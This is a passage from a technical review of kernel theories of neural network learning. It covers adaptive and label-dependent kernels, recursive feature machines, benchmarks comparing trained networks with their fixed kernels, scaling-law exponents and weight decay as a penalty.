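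With one training input of length one and a reading y, the equations can be solved by hand. For an active ReLU unit they reduce to $h = (\gamma r/\lambda)\,a$ and $a = (\gamma r/\lambda)\,h$. Both can hold only if r = λ/γ, so the fit misses the reading by λ/γ for any y with γy > λ. The average of $h^2$ over the units is then γy − λ, and the kernel after training is twice that at the training input. With γ = 1, λ = 0.1 and y = 1, the kernel is 1.8 and the prediction is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9. If y = 2, the kernel is 3.8 and the prediction is 2 × 3.8/(3.8 + 0.2) = 1.9. Had the kernel stayed fixed at 1.8, doubling y would have doubled the prediction to 1.8. If γy is below λ, all the units shrink to zero and the network learns nothing.

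In this example, the equations fix the average of $h^2$ but not how $h$ varies from unit to unit. Lauditi and colleagues find that this variation depends on the distribution of the initial weights. The final kernel can therefore depend on the path that training took.

Their main test was telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, again with 5,000 hidden units, and with γ = 0.3. The adaptive kernels matched the trained networks and had a lower test loss than the NNGP kernel, except over a narrow range of small training sets, where the NNGP kernel did better because the feature-learning networks overfitted. The theory also closely matched the measured test loss of a convolutional network with one hidden layer of about a thousand channels, which beat a fully connected network on larger training sets. Training with strong feature learning led to rapid overfitting on 100 images but much less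 overfitting on 1,000.

The evidence for deep networks is weaker. For a network with five hidden layers and 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, which shows that they are a stable solution but not that the solver would have found them from a different starting point. The computation needed to simulate the units also grows with the cube of the number of examples, so all of these experiments use small data sets.

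### Bayesian networks whose kernels depend on the labels

The labels also have no influence on the NNGP kernel, even after Bayesian conditioning. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, a physics course on feature learning, attribute this to taking the width to infinity first, while the data set stays the same size. They derive two accounts of what happens when the width and the data set grow in proportion, and show how the two are related. In one, the labels only rescale the NNGP kernel, while in the other the kernel can change more freely.

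Lauditi and colleagues obtain a label-dependent kernel in a different way, by using the smaller output scaling under which features change even at infinite width. They add noise to gradient descent with weight decay, which makes training sample from a Bayesian posterior. The average prediction is again a ridge fit, this time with the kernel of the last hidden layer. For a linear activation function the change in the kernel has a simple form. Suppose that the training inputs are orthonormal, the column of labels Y has length one, the prior variances are one and the noise is negligible. With L hidden layers, the NNGP kernel matrix I becomes

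$$I + (c-1)\,YY^\top, \qquad c = \Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{c}\Big)^L.$$

With one hidden layer and γ² = 2, c equals 2, so learning doubles the kernel in the label direction and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. With two hidden layers, c is about 2.88.

Rescaling the kernel matters much less, because for the mean prediction it is equivalent to changing the ridge penalty. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026), learning only rescales the kernel of a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output when width and data grow together. For L hidden layers, the paper proposes an approximation in which at most L numbers, determined by the data, describe the whole effect of learning. In convolutional networks, the labels also change the kernel's shape by reweighting local patches of the input.

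They tested the approximation by sampling from the posterior of networks with 200 units per layer on handwritten digits. It accounted for 99.3% of the variation in training error and 99.9% of the variation in test error across depths and sample sizes, but became less accurate when the depth and the data set were both large. Scaling the output down, as Lauditi and colleagues do, also improved predictions here. The average prediction changed little, and according to the approximation, the gain came mainly from a smaller variance between sampled networks.

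A kernel can change shape in response to the labels without any benefit. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) examines the kernel after one gradient step in a network with linear activations. The step adds one feature, built from the labels, to the kernel. Ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old prediction multiplied by a constant, which is one if there is no ridge penalty. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to identify which change in the kernel helps and why training produces it.

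### Recursive feature machines

One proposal is that training gives more weight to the input directions that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, put this in terms of two matrices. If W holds the weights of a layer, $W^\top W$ describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. The average gradient outer product,

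$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

describes how strongly the output responds to each direction, where the gradients are with respect to the layer's input instead of the parameters. Their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, is that the two matrices are proportional in a trained network. On 121 tabular data sets, the median correlation between them was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers. On four tasks with photographs of faces, it was at least 0.97 for the first layer. They proved the ansatz only in simplified cases, such as training one layer at a time. Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

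Since any smooth predictor has gradients, the same reweighting can be applied to a kernel method. The result is the recursive feature machine, or RFM:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel regression in which the squared distance between inputs s and t is $(s-t)^\top M (s-t)$.
3. Calculate the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, and replace M by the average of the outer products.
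4. Return to step 2.

Later versions usually also take a power of M, most often the square root, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes.

A small example shows the effect. Let the training inputs be the four corners (±1, ±1) and let the label be the first coordinate, so that the second is irrelevant. Start with the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|s-t\|^2/8)$ and fit exactly. At every corner the slope along the first coordinate is $0.5/(\sqrt e - 1) = 0.771$. The slope along the second should be zero, but the fit sinks towards zero away from the data, so it is $0.5/(\sqrt e+1) = 0.189$ in size, with a sign that varies from corner to corner. The products of the two slopes cancel in the average, which leaves

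$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.594 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.036 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new distance gives the first coordinate about 17 times the weight of the second. At the new input (1, 3), where the right answer is 1, the original fit predicts 0.46 and the refitted one predicts 0.97. Another round raises the ratio of the weights to about 9,500 and the prediction to above 0.999.

On the 121 tabular data sets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared RFMs, using a Laplace kernel, with other methods:

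| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Ridge regression, fixed Laplace kernel | 83.76% |
| Ridge regression, NTK | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The RFMs took 40 minutes and the networks five hours. Learning the kernel gained a useful but modest 1.6 percentage points, and the fixed Laplace kernel already beat the networks. These data sets are therefore poorly suited to finding out why networks do so well on images and text. RFMs also learn only a weighting of the raw inputs, which corresponds to the first layer of a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open when deeper features help.

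Like neural networks, RFMs can show grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of 553 photographs of airplanes and trucks, with its colour indicating the class. The RFM fitted the training images perfectly from the first round, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over the rounds as M concentrated on the star. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking in RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61. The star experiment also shows that a learned kernel uses whatever predicts the labels, including shortcuts the investigator would not want.

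Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that the gradients of a kernel fit often reveal the directions the target depends on, even when the fit predicts poorly. Their inputs have d coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial that depends on only a few directions. If the target has degree four but its part of degree at most two already involves every relevant direction, predicting it accurately with a fixed kernel takes on the order of $d^4$ examples. Finding the directions from the gradients of the same kernel fit takes only slightly more than $d^2$. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is somewhat over 10,000 examples instead of 100 million. A second fit then needs only those few directions.

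The method can also fail. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives a case with Gaussian inputs in which the relevant directions receive a vanishing share of the total weight in M, even when one averages the gradients over fresh inputs.

Work on RFMs has grown quickly. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists applications to tabular data, to speeding up optimisation, and to monitoring and steering AI models. For monitoring, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends RFMs for concepts that a linear classifier would miss because they correspond to several directions in a model's internal activity or depend on them nonlinearly. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to close a remaining gap between RFMs and neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

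### Ridge theory on the kernels of pretrained networks

If a learned kernel is the right one, the theory of ridge regression should predict the test error of a fit that uses it. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *More Than a Toy*, using residual networks pretrained to classify ImageNet. They calculated each network's NTK at its trained weights, with a new random output layer, and used it for kernel regression on other image datasets. They compared this with fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on the new task, and with linear regression on the last layer's features.

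| Method | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-34) | Flowers-102 (ResNet-50) | Food-101 (ResNet-101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.3% | 15.9% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Kernel regression | 6.7% | 19.0% | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Last layer only | 14.0% | 33.9% | 9.7% | 33.7% |

The figures are test error rates. Kernel regression came much closer to fine-tuning than the last layer did, although a gap of one to six points remained.

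They then predicted the squared test error from the training data alone by generalised cross-validation. Over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, the correlation between predicted and measured error was between 0.979 and 0.999, and more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured value. Estimates based on the norm of the solution had the wrong sign because the norm grew with more data while the test error fell.

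Pretraining helped by putting much more of the label signal on the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels fell more slowly than those of random networks, which on its own would make prediction worse. On CIFAR-10, the test error of the best ridge fit fell as the number of examples to the power −0.162 for the pretrained kernel and −0.059 for the random one. At those rates, halving the error takes about 72 times as much data with the pretrained kernel and about 130,000 times as much with the random one.

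Misiakiewicz and Saeed's 2024 proof later gave this use of cross-validation stronger theoretical support. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) adjusted a network's parameters to minimise the cross-validation estimate itself, using only the network's NTK and ignoring its output. In a simulated task with ten inputs and 1,000 examples, the resulting kernel had the lowest test error, followed by the after kernel of a conventionally trained network and then that network itself. Their kernel also did better on a particle physics data set and matched RFMs on a standard benchmark of tabular data.

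### When the kernel comes from the same labels

The test-error formula assumes a fixed kernel, so it can be badly wrong for an after kernel computed from the training labels. Suppose n labels of 1 or −1 come from coin tosses, so no predictor can have a mean squared error below 1 on new labels. Let the kernel matrix be $I + \frac{18}{n}YY^\top$, which has the form that Lauditi and colleagues derive for linear networks. With λ = 1, ridge regression shrinks every residual to 1/20, for a training error of 0.0025. Generalised cross-validation divides this by about 1/4, because the fit uses about half of its n units of learnability. The resulting estimate of the test error is 0.01, which is too low by a factor of at least 100.

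As an explanation of generalisation, the formula that follows from weight decay has the same weakness. At convergence, it holds both for a network that has learned to recognise photographs and for one that has memorised random labels, so by the standard that Zhang and colleagues set, it cannot explain why the first network generalises. The difference between the two networks must lie in how their kernels treat new inputs, and so in how training determined the kernel. *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior* (2018), an older paper on kernel learning, explicitly notes a similar gap. Its guarantees cover how well the learned kernel matches the labels, but not the predictor then trained with it.

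Using separate data to learn the kernel and to fit the ridge regression avoids the problem. Wei and colleagues did this by learning their kernels from ImageNet labels and fitting the ridge regression to labels from other data sets. Their accurate predictions are therefore a fair test of the theory, but they take the pretrained kernel as given. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that after kernels also perform as well as the network when the kernel regression uses data that the network was not trained on. This is good evidence that the kernel has captured something general, not merely the training labels.

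Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the after kernel of a network trained on n examples, when fitted to the same n examples, nearly matches the network, while the initial kernel does not. They ask how much the kernel needs to depend on the data. If it hardly changes beyond some number of examples, one could learn it once and then keep it fixed.

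Another reply is that using the labels to choose a kernel causes only limited overfitting if there are few kernels to choose from. *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (2009) bounds the test error when a combination of p given kernels is learned from the same sample as the predictor, and the bound depends only mildly on p. Cross-validating a kernel's width, as Hogg and Villar recommend, is a small case of this. The L numbers of Baglioni and colleagues would also allow little overfitting, but an RFM learns a d by d matrix and an after kernel depends on every weight in the network. For such kernels, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) bounds the error using all the kernels that training could have produced from other samples. The bound is useful only if those kernels are sufficiently alike.

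Schwab and colleagues optimise their estimate of the test error using the same labels they compute it from, so the coin-toss example applies to their method too. The evidence for their claim is the measured test errors, not the estimate.

The most direct reply is to prove that a particular way of learning the kernel succeeds. Zhu and colleagues prove this for one round of the RFM, even when the same noisy examples are used for both the fit and the gradients. Their theorem requires a polynomial target that depends on only a few directions of the input, so its explanation of the learned kernel depends on the task having this structure.

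## Do trained networks predict better than their own fixed kernels?

If a trained network is in effect a ridge fit with its initial kernel, regression with that kernel should predict about as well as the network. If networks generalise because they learn features, kernel regression should do worse. Researchers can test this by comparing regression using the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network with an ordinary network of the same architecture trained on the same data.

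Trained networks have usually predicted better than their fixed kernels on small photographs, by about one percentage point to more than ten. Fixed kernels have matched or beaten the networks for fully connected architectures, on some small data sets and on some scientific data. Most of these comparisons leave so much uncontrolled that the gap at any one data size is hard to interpret. Comparing how fast the error falls as the data grow is more informative, and on that measure the evidence favours the networks.

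### Benchmarks on small photographs

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) published the first efficient algorithm for computing exact NTKs for convolutional networks. Their experiments used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and left out training aids that the theory does not cover, such as random cropping, weight decay and batch normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer to steady training). The networks had 1,024 channels and between 3 and 21 layers. Some ended in global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, so that an object's position matters less.

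With pooling, the best kernel had a test accuracy of 77.43% and the best network 83.75%. Without pooling, the kernels were more accurate at 3, 4 and 6 layers, but the networks kept improving with depth and reached 75.57% at 21 layers, compared with 64.09% for the kernel. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the kernel regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

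Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, investigated which training practices account for the gap. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for choosing settings. Their base networks stayed close to the theory's conditions, with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The kernel was more accurate for two of the three architectures. The fully connected network reached 46.2% accuracy, against 58.3% for its NTK, and the convolutional network without pooling reached 60.7%, against 66.8%. Only the pooled network beat its kernel, with 80.6% against 77.0%.

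Weight decay and early stopping together raised the unpooled convolutional network's accuracy by about 15 points, well above its kernel's. Lee and colleagues link this to the infinite-width limit, where sharing filters across an image has no effect on the predictions of a network without pooling. They conjecture that a network can exploit the shared filters only when it is far from the kernel regime. They also found that the NNGP kernel usually predicted better than the NTK. The NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, so training the hidden layers seems to bring no gain while the kernel stays fixed.

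Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, narrowed the gap by choosing a better architecture. They built NNGP kernels to match Myrtle, a family of simple, accurate convolutional networks. Without augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), the ten-layer kernel reached 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the network 91.2%. Replacing the ReLU step with a Gaussian function raised the kernel's accuracy to 88.2%. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) had already reported a kernel that reached 89% with mirrored images, matching the network AlexNet. But that kernel first passed the images through filters made from random patches of the training images, so it depended on those images, though not on their labels.

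The largest comparison is *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which spread the computation over many machines to handle up to five million examples. On CIFAR-10, expanded twentyfold with altered copies of the images, its best kernel reached 91.2%, the highest accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time. The network with the matching architecture had reached 96.0% with augmentation, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. On 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m, however, a Myrtle kernel matched the accuracy of a residual network trained on the same images.

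The table gives test accuracies. Where a study tried several depths or settings, each column has the best result for a single predictor.

| Study | Data and number of training images | Architecture | Fixed kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Convolutional, no pooling | 66.0% | 75.6% |
| Arora and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Convolutional, pooled | 77.4% | 83.8% |
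| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 45,000 | Fully connected | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 45,000 | Convolutional, no pooling | 69.8% | 77.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 45,000 | Convolutional, pooled | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 45,000, augmented | Fully connected | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 45,000, augmented | Convolutional, pooled | 84.8% | 86.7% |
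| Shankar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Myrtle, ten layers | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Shankar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 and mirror images | Myrtle, ten layers | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 50,000 | Myrtle, ten layers | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Adlam and colleagues | CIFAR-10, augmented (1 million for the kernel) | Myrtle, ten layers | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| Adlam and colleagues | CIFAR-5m, 1.6 million for the kernel | Myrtle kernel, residual network | 89.5% | 89.4% |
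| Adlam and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 | Myrtle kernel, two other networks | 44.7% | 43.1% and 45.4% |

These benchmarks date from 2019 to 2023 and use small networks. More recent work, such as the 2025 experiments by Lauditi and colleagues, mainly compares networks with kernels that adapt to the labels.

### Where the fixed kernel wins or ties

The kernel's advantage over fully connected networks seems to come mostly from the networks' random initial weights, which add variance to their predictions, whereas the kernel formula gives the average prediction directly. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose from about 47% to 58%, level with the kernel. Networks with pooling already beat their kernels, and averaging widened the gap. The kernel's advantage also depends on training without augmented images, since a single fully connected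 network trained with them beat the kernel by seven points.

Shankar and colleagues trained a Myrtle network on small random subsets of CIFAR-10, and it did much worse than both its own kernel and an NTK. After they added batch normalisation, the network beat both. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, the plain network reached 64.7% accuracy against the kernel's 65.3%, and batch normalisation raised the network to 70.3%. They suspect that the plain networks were hard to train. If so, these results reflect optimisation difficulties and do not show that a fixed basis suits small samples better.

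Kernels do well on tabular data, as the comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed. Shankar and colleagues retested the NTK and a Gaussian kernel on 90 tabular data sets of at most 5,000 examples each, where earlier work had found the NTK better. When they chose each kernel's settings by averaging over four validation splits instead of using one, the difference disappeared, with average accuracies of 83.2% for the NTK and 83.4% for the Gaussian kernel. Since an ordinary smooth kernel does just as well as the NTK here, the kernels' success does not depend on anything specific to a network's architecture. It is therefore weak support for the fixed-kernel view of networks.

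Adlam and colleagues provide better evidence, from biology, that a fixed kernel with a suitable architecture can compete with trained networks on sizeable scientific data sets, at least when the networks are fairly simple. They used between 82,000 and 284,000 examples to predict how mutations in a virus's shell protein affect its fitness. On three of six ways of splitting the data, the kernel's rank correlation with the measurements was higher than that of the best earlier method, with the largest gain from 0.48 to 0.64. On the other three it was lower by 0.03 to 0.05. On a task with 350,000 small molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, against 0.202 and 0.227 for two plain graph networks and 0.301 for the best network.

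Learning features can also do harm when data are scarce, as in the overfitting that Lauditi and colleagues saw on 100 images.

### What the benchmarks cannot separate

Augmentation adds little computation for a network, which can train on a new variant of each image in every pass through the data. A kernel method has to treat every variant as another example. Shankar and colleagues point out that 100 variants per image would make the kernel matrix 10,000 times larger and the solution perhaps a million times slower to compute. Their largest kernel matrices already took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and the five-million-example matrix of Adlam and colleagues takes up about 100 terabytes. The gap of nearly five points on augmented CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect a limit on computation. Twentyfold augmentation closed only a little of the gap, and nobody knows how much thousandfold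 augmentation would close.

Preprocessing matters more for kernels than for networks. Without whitening, the five-layer Myrtle kernel lost 8.1 points of accuracy and the matching network lost 2.0. Partial whitening raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' pooled NTK from 77.0% to 83.2%, a gain about as large as the gap Arora and colleagues had reported between networks and kernels without whitening. Networks gain from whitening too, but a gap of a few points can depend on choices that have little to do with feature learning.

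Some biases ran in the other direction as well. Shankar and colleagues chose one setting of their kernel method to maximise accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, which raised that accuracy by about 0.3 points. Arora and colleagues reported each network's best result among three learning rates. Neither choice changes the overall conclusion.

The two predictors also often have different architectures. No finite network corresponds to the Gaussian version of the Myrtle kernel, and the kernels have no counterpart to batch normalisation. In the CIFAR-5m and Tiny ImageNet ties, the networks had a different type of architecture from the kernels. These results show that some fixed kernel can match some network, but not that a network does no better than its own kernel.

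A network deliberately kept lazy can be less accurate than an exact fit with its kernel. Lee and colleagues trained the linear approximation of a pooled network for more than ten million steps. Its training accuracy stayed below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, while the exact kernel fit reached 77% test accuracy. The approximation did worse because it learned slowly along components with very small eigenvalues, as did the lazy VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues.

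### How fast the error falls with more data

A network can predict better than its kernel at one training-set size and worse at another, so *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* compares whole learning curves. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran trained a 64-channel Myrtle network, its linear approximation at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK on increasingly large sets of dog and horse images from CIFAR-5m. All three used the same optimiser and the scaling under which they coincide at infinite width, so any difference between them comes from finite width.

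In each case the test error fell roughly as $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $b$ was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the initial network's kernel. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the initial network's kernel.

Suppose the network and the infinite-width kernel have the same error at 1,000 examples. If the power laws hold, at a million examples the network's error has fallen by a factor of 8.3 and the kernel's by 4.4, so the kernel's error is nearly twice the network's. If the kernel instead starts with half the network's error, its error stays lower until the data have grown about 1,600-fold, and the network's is lower from then on. A kernel can thus have the lower error in every comparison on small data sets and still be the worse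 account of how networks learn from large ones. Tuning and preprocessing often change the error by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent.

The difference in exponents persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the set-up. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333, and a rate ten times lower gave 0.262. Using the whole training set at every step, dropping momentum or training without early stopping left the exponent between 0.29 and 0.31. The infinite-width kernel's exponent stayed at about 0.21 or 0.22 throughout.

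Their most convincing experiment varies only the width. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as they added channels, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was stronger when the task was to classify house-number digits as even or odd, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. Widening the network brings it closer to a fixed kernel, and here it eventually made the predictions worse, which is hard to explain unless the kernel's change during training was helping.

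Vyas and colleagues claim only that such cases exist. They used two-class tasks on small images, compared each network with its own NTK rather than the best available kernel, and fitted power laws over a limited range. Adlam and colleagues found that, over four to five orders of magnitude in training-set size, the exponent for test loss was larger for convolutional kernels than for fully connected ones, and larger still with pooling. A better fixed kernel might therefore close part of the gap in rates too.

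### When learned features change the rate

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of when the rates should differ. They expand the target in the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width NTK at initialisation, whose eigenvalues fall as $\mu_j = j^{-\alpha}$. If the total signal on all components beyond the k-th is proportional to $k^{-\alpha\nu}$, then a larger ν means an easier target for the initial kernel. When the signal on component j is $j^{-\beta}$, as in the earlier power-law examples, ν = (β − 1)/α.

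Training uses fresh examples at every step, so the training time t also measures the amount of data. By time t, gradient descent with a fixed kernel has learned the components whose eigenvalues exceed about 1/t, which are the first $t^{1/\alpha}$. The squared error is then the signal in the remaining components, which is proportional to $t^{-\nu}$.

In the theory's simplified network, training also changes the features, and the kernel grows as long as there is error left to fit. If the error falls as $t^{-\chi}$ with χ below one, the kernel grows as $t^{1-\chi}$. Training for time t then achieves as much as a fixed kernel would in a time proportional to $t \cdot t^{1-\chi} = t^{2-\chi}$. The remaining error is therefore proportional to $t^{-\nu(2-\chi)}$. The two expressions for the error must agree, so χ = ν(2 − χ), which gives

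$$\chi = \frac{2\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

With ν = 1/2, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 4 times. For very hard targets, with ν near zero, the exponent almost doubles. If ν is above one, the error falls so quickly that the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at ν, though feature learning can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

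The weighted ridge penalty of the target, $\sum_j v_j^2/\mu_j$, is finite when ν > 1 and infinite when ν < 1. A typical draw from the Gaussian process with the initial kernel has ν = 1 − 1/α, so by this measure it is always a hard target. Bordelon and colleagues argue that targets in real data sets are usually hard too.

They tested the prediction on four-layer fully connected networks learning functions on a circle. For a ReLU network, the eigenvalues fall as $1/j^2$. If the target's Fourier coefficients fall as $1/j$, then $\nu = 1/2$ and feature learning should help. If they fall as $1/j^2$, then $\nu = 3/2$ and the rate should not change. The measured rates followed the formula closely across the targets and activation functions they tried. The formula also held for a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks followed the predicted rate at first and later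 learned faster than predicted.

The theory therefore seems to underestimate what feature learning does on photographs. One likely reason is that its features are always linear combinations of the initial ones, while a real network can also learn features outside their span. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. As a rough check on the learning curves of Vyas and colleagues, the theory predicts that feature learning would raise the fixed-kernel exponent from 0.213 to 0.351. The measured exponent is 0.307. This comparison is weak evidence, because their exponents are for classification error on training sets that the networks saw many times.

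Another prediction is that the ranking of architectures by their fixed kernels should carry over to the trained networks. This holds for the three Myrtle architectures, where deeper versions do better both as kernels and as trained networks. It fails for the unpooled convolutional networks of Arora and colleagues, whose kernels got slightly worse from 6 layers to 21 while the trained networks improved by more than 11 points. Bordelon and colleagues call for more testing of this prediction.

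### How the kernel moves during training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the NTK as ordinary networks trained. Their work is a main source of the idea that the kernel changes quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and slowly afterwards. If the kernel changed only briefly, one could treat the rest of training as a ridge fit with a fixed kernel.

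Vyas and colleagues extracted a network's NTK at many points during its training on 64,000 images, then fitted the whole training set with each extracted kernel. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernels did not improve and the network behaved like its initial linear approximation. After that, the kernels' error fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had almost fitted its training data, at 32 epochs.

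The two findings are compatible, as Vyas and colleagues note. If a kernel's error falls by the same fraction each time training time doubles, as from epoch 1 to 2 or from epoch 16 to 32, then on an ordinary time axis it appears to improve quickly at first and then slow down. The experiment did show a lazy regime, but it ended after half an epoch, and the kernel did not clearly settle at any later point. Some finite-width theories allow the kernel to change but assume that the corresponding higher-order terms stay constant. Vyas and colleagues found that these terms also changed significantly.

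The kernel also kept improving as the network trained on more data. Kernels taken from networks trained on up to about a million images were all fitted to just 500 images, and their error fell steadily as the network's own training set grew. Kernels fixed after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, lower even than the initial kernel's 0.185. These kernels already reflect thousands of labels for the same task, so they predict well from few examples and have less to gain from more. A kernel learned once from a moderate sample therefore cannot keep pace with a network that goes on learning features.

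Wei and colleagues found a higher exponent for pretrained kernels than for random ones, but the pretraining was on ImageNet and used no labels from the new task. Which effect appears probably depends on how much of the task the kernel has already learned.

Researchers still lack a complete theory of when the final kernel reproduces the network, as Lauditi and colleagues note.

### What would decide the matter

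A decisive experiment would measure learning curves over at least three orders of magnitude of data, on several kinds of task, including text and large photographs. It would compare each network with the exact NNGP kernel and NTK of the same architecture, using the same augmented images and preprocessing, and tune them with equal effort on held-out data. The fixed-kernel view would survive as an account of how networks learn from data if the curves were parallel, with only a constant factor between networks and kernels, but not if the networks' curves were steeper on most tasks.

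Measuring ν beforehand from the initial kernel and the labels would make the test more precise, because the theory of Bordelon and colleagues would then predict on which tasks the slopes should differ and by how much. The theory would be refuted if the network still learned at a faster rate than the kernel on a task with ν clearly above one.

The main obstacle is computation, which for kernels with pooling grows with the square of the number of pixels. Adlam and colleagues estimate that moving from CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels to ImageNet's standard 224 × 224 would take 2,401 times as much computation per image.

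## Does weight decay still act as a ridge penalty once features move?

For a linear model with fixed basis functions, weight decay is a ridge penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian process over functions. In a network, the parameters of different layers multiply one another, so the same sum of squared parameters can penalise the function the network computes very differently.

### A ridge penalty whose feature weights also train

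Consider one ReLU unit with a single input, $a\,\rho(wt+b)$. Its output is zero on one side of some point and a straight line on the other, so the unit adds one kink to the network's curve. The slope changes there by $\beta = a|w|$. Doubling w and b and halving a leaves the curve unchanged, so many pairs of weights give the same β at different costs:

$$a^2 + w^2 = \frac{\beta^2}{w^2} + w^2.$$

The first term on the right is the weighted ridge penalty from the derivation of the Gaussian process mean, with feature weight $w^2$. If $w$ stays fixed, the second term is a constant and the fit is ordinary ridge regression. If $w$ also trains, the second term, $w^2$, varies too, and the total is smallest at $w^2 = |\beta|$, where it equals $2|\beta|$. Weight decay on both layers therefore penalises the absolute size of each slope change, and an absolute-value penalty has no kernel form.

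Adding up the slope changes of a curve gives the integral of $|f''|$. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that if weight decay applies to all weights except the biases, the lowest penalty for producing a function f is 2λ times

$$\max\Big(\int |f''(t)|\,dt,\ |f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\Big).$$

The second quantity matters only for curves with an overall slope. The result does not require infinite width, since a network with n + 1 hidden units can reach the minimum for n data points.

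Fixing the hidden layer changes the penalty. Suppose the kinks are fixed at random places, the input weights are all 1 or −1, and a ridge penalty applies to the output weights. One unit that changes the slope by 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but ten neighbouring units that each change it by 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. A penalty on absolute values would be 1 in both cases, so the ridge penalty favours gradual bending by comparison. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, prove that as the number of units grows, the ridge penalty becomes an integral of $(f'')^2$ in which bending counts for less where kinks are plentiful. If the kinks are evenly spread, the fit is a cubic smoothing spline, a curve made of cubic pieces.

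Training without any penalty can produce either type of curve. According to *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019), one-dimensional ReLU networks in the kernel regime fit cubic splines when the initial kinks are evenly spread. When the features move, the kinks gather at the data points and the fit tends towards straight lines between them. The regime depends on the relative size of the two layers' initial weights and on how the output scales with width.

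### Three data points

If the readings at t = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0, both fits become exact as λ shrinks to zero.

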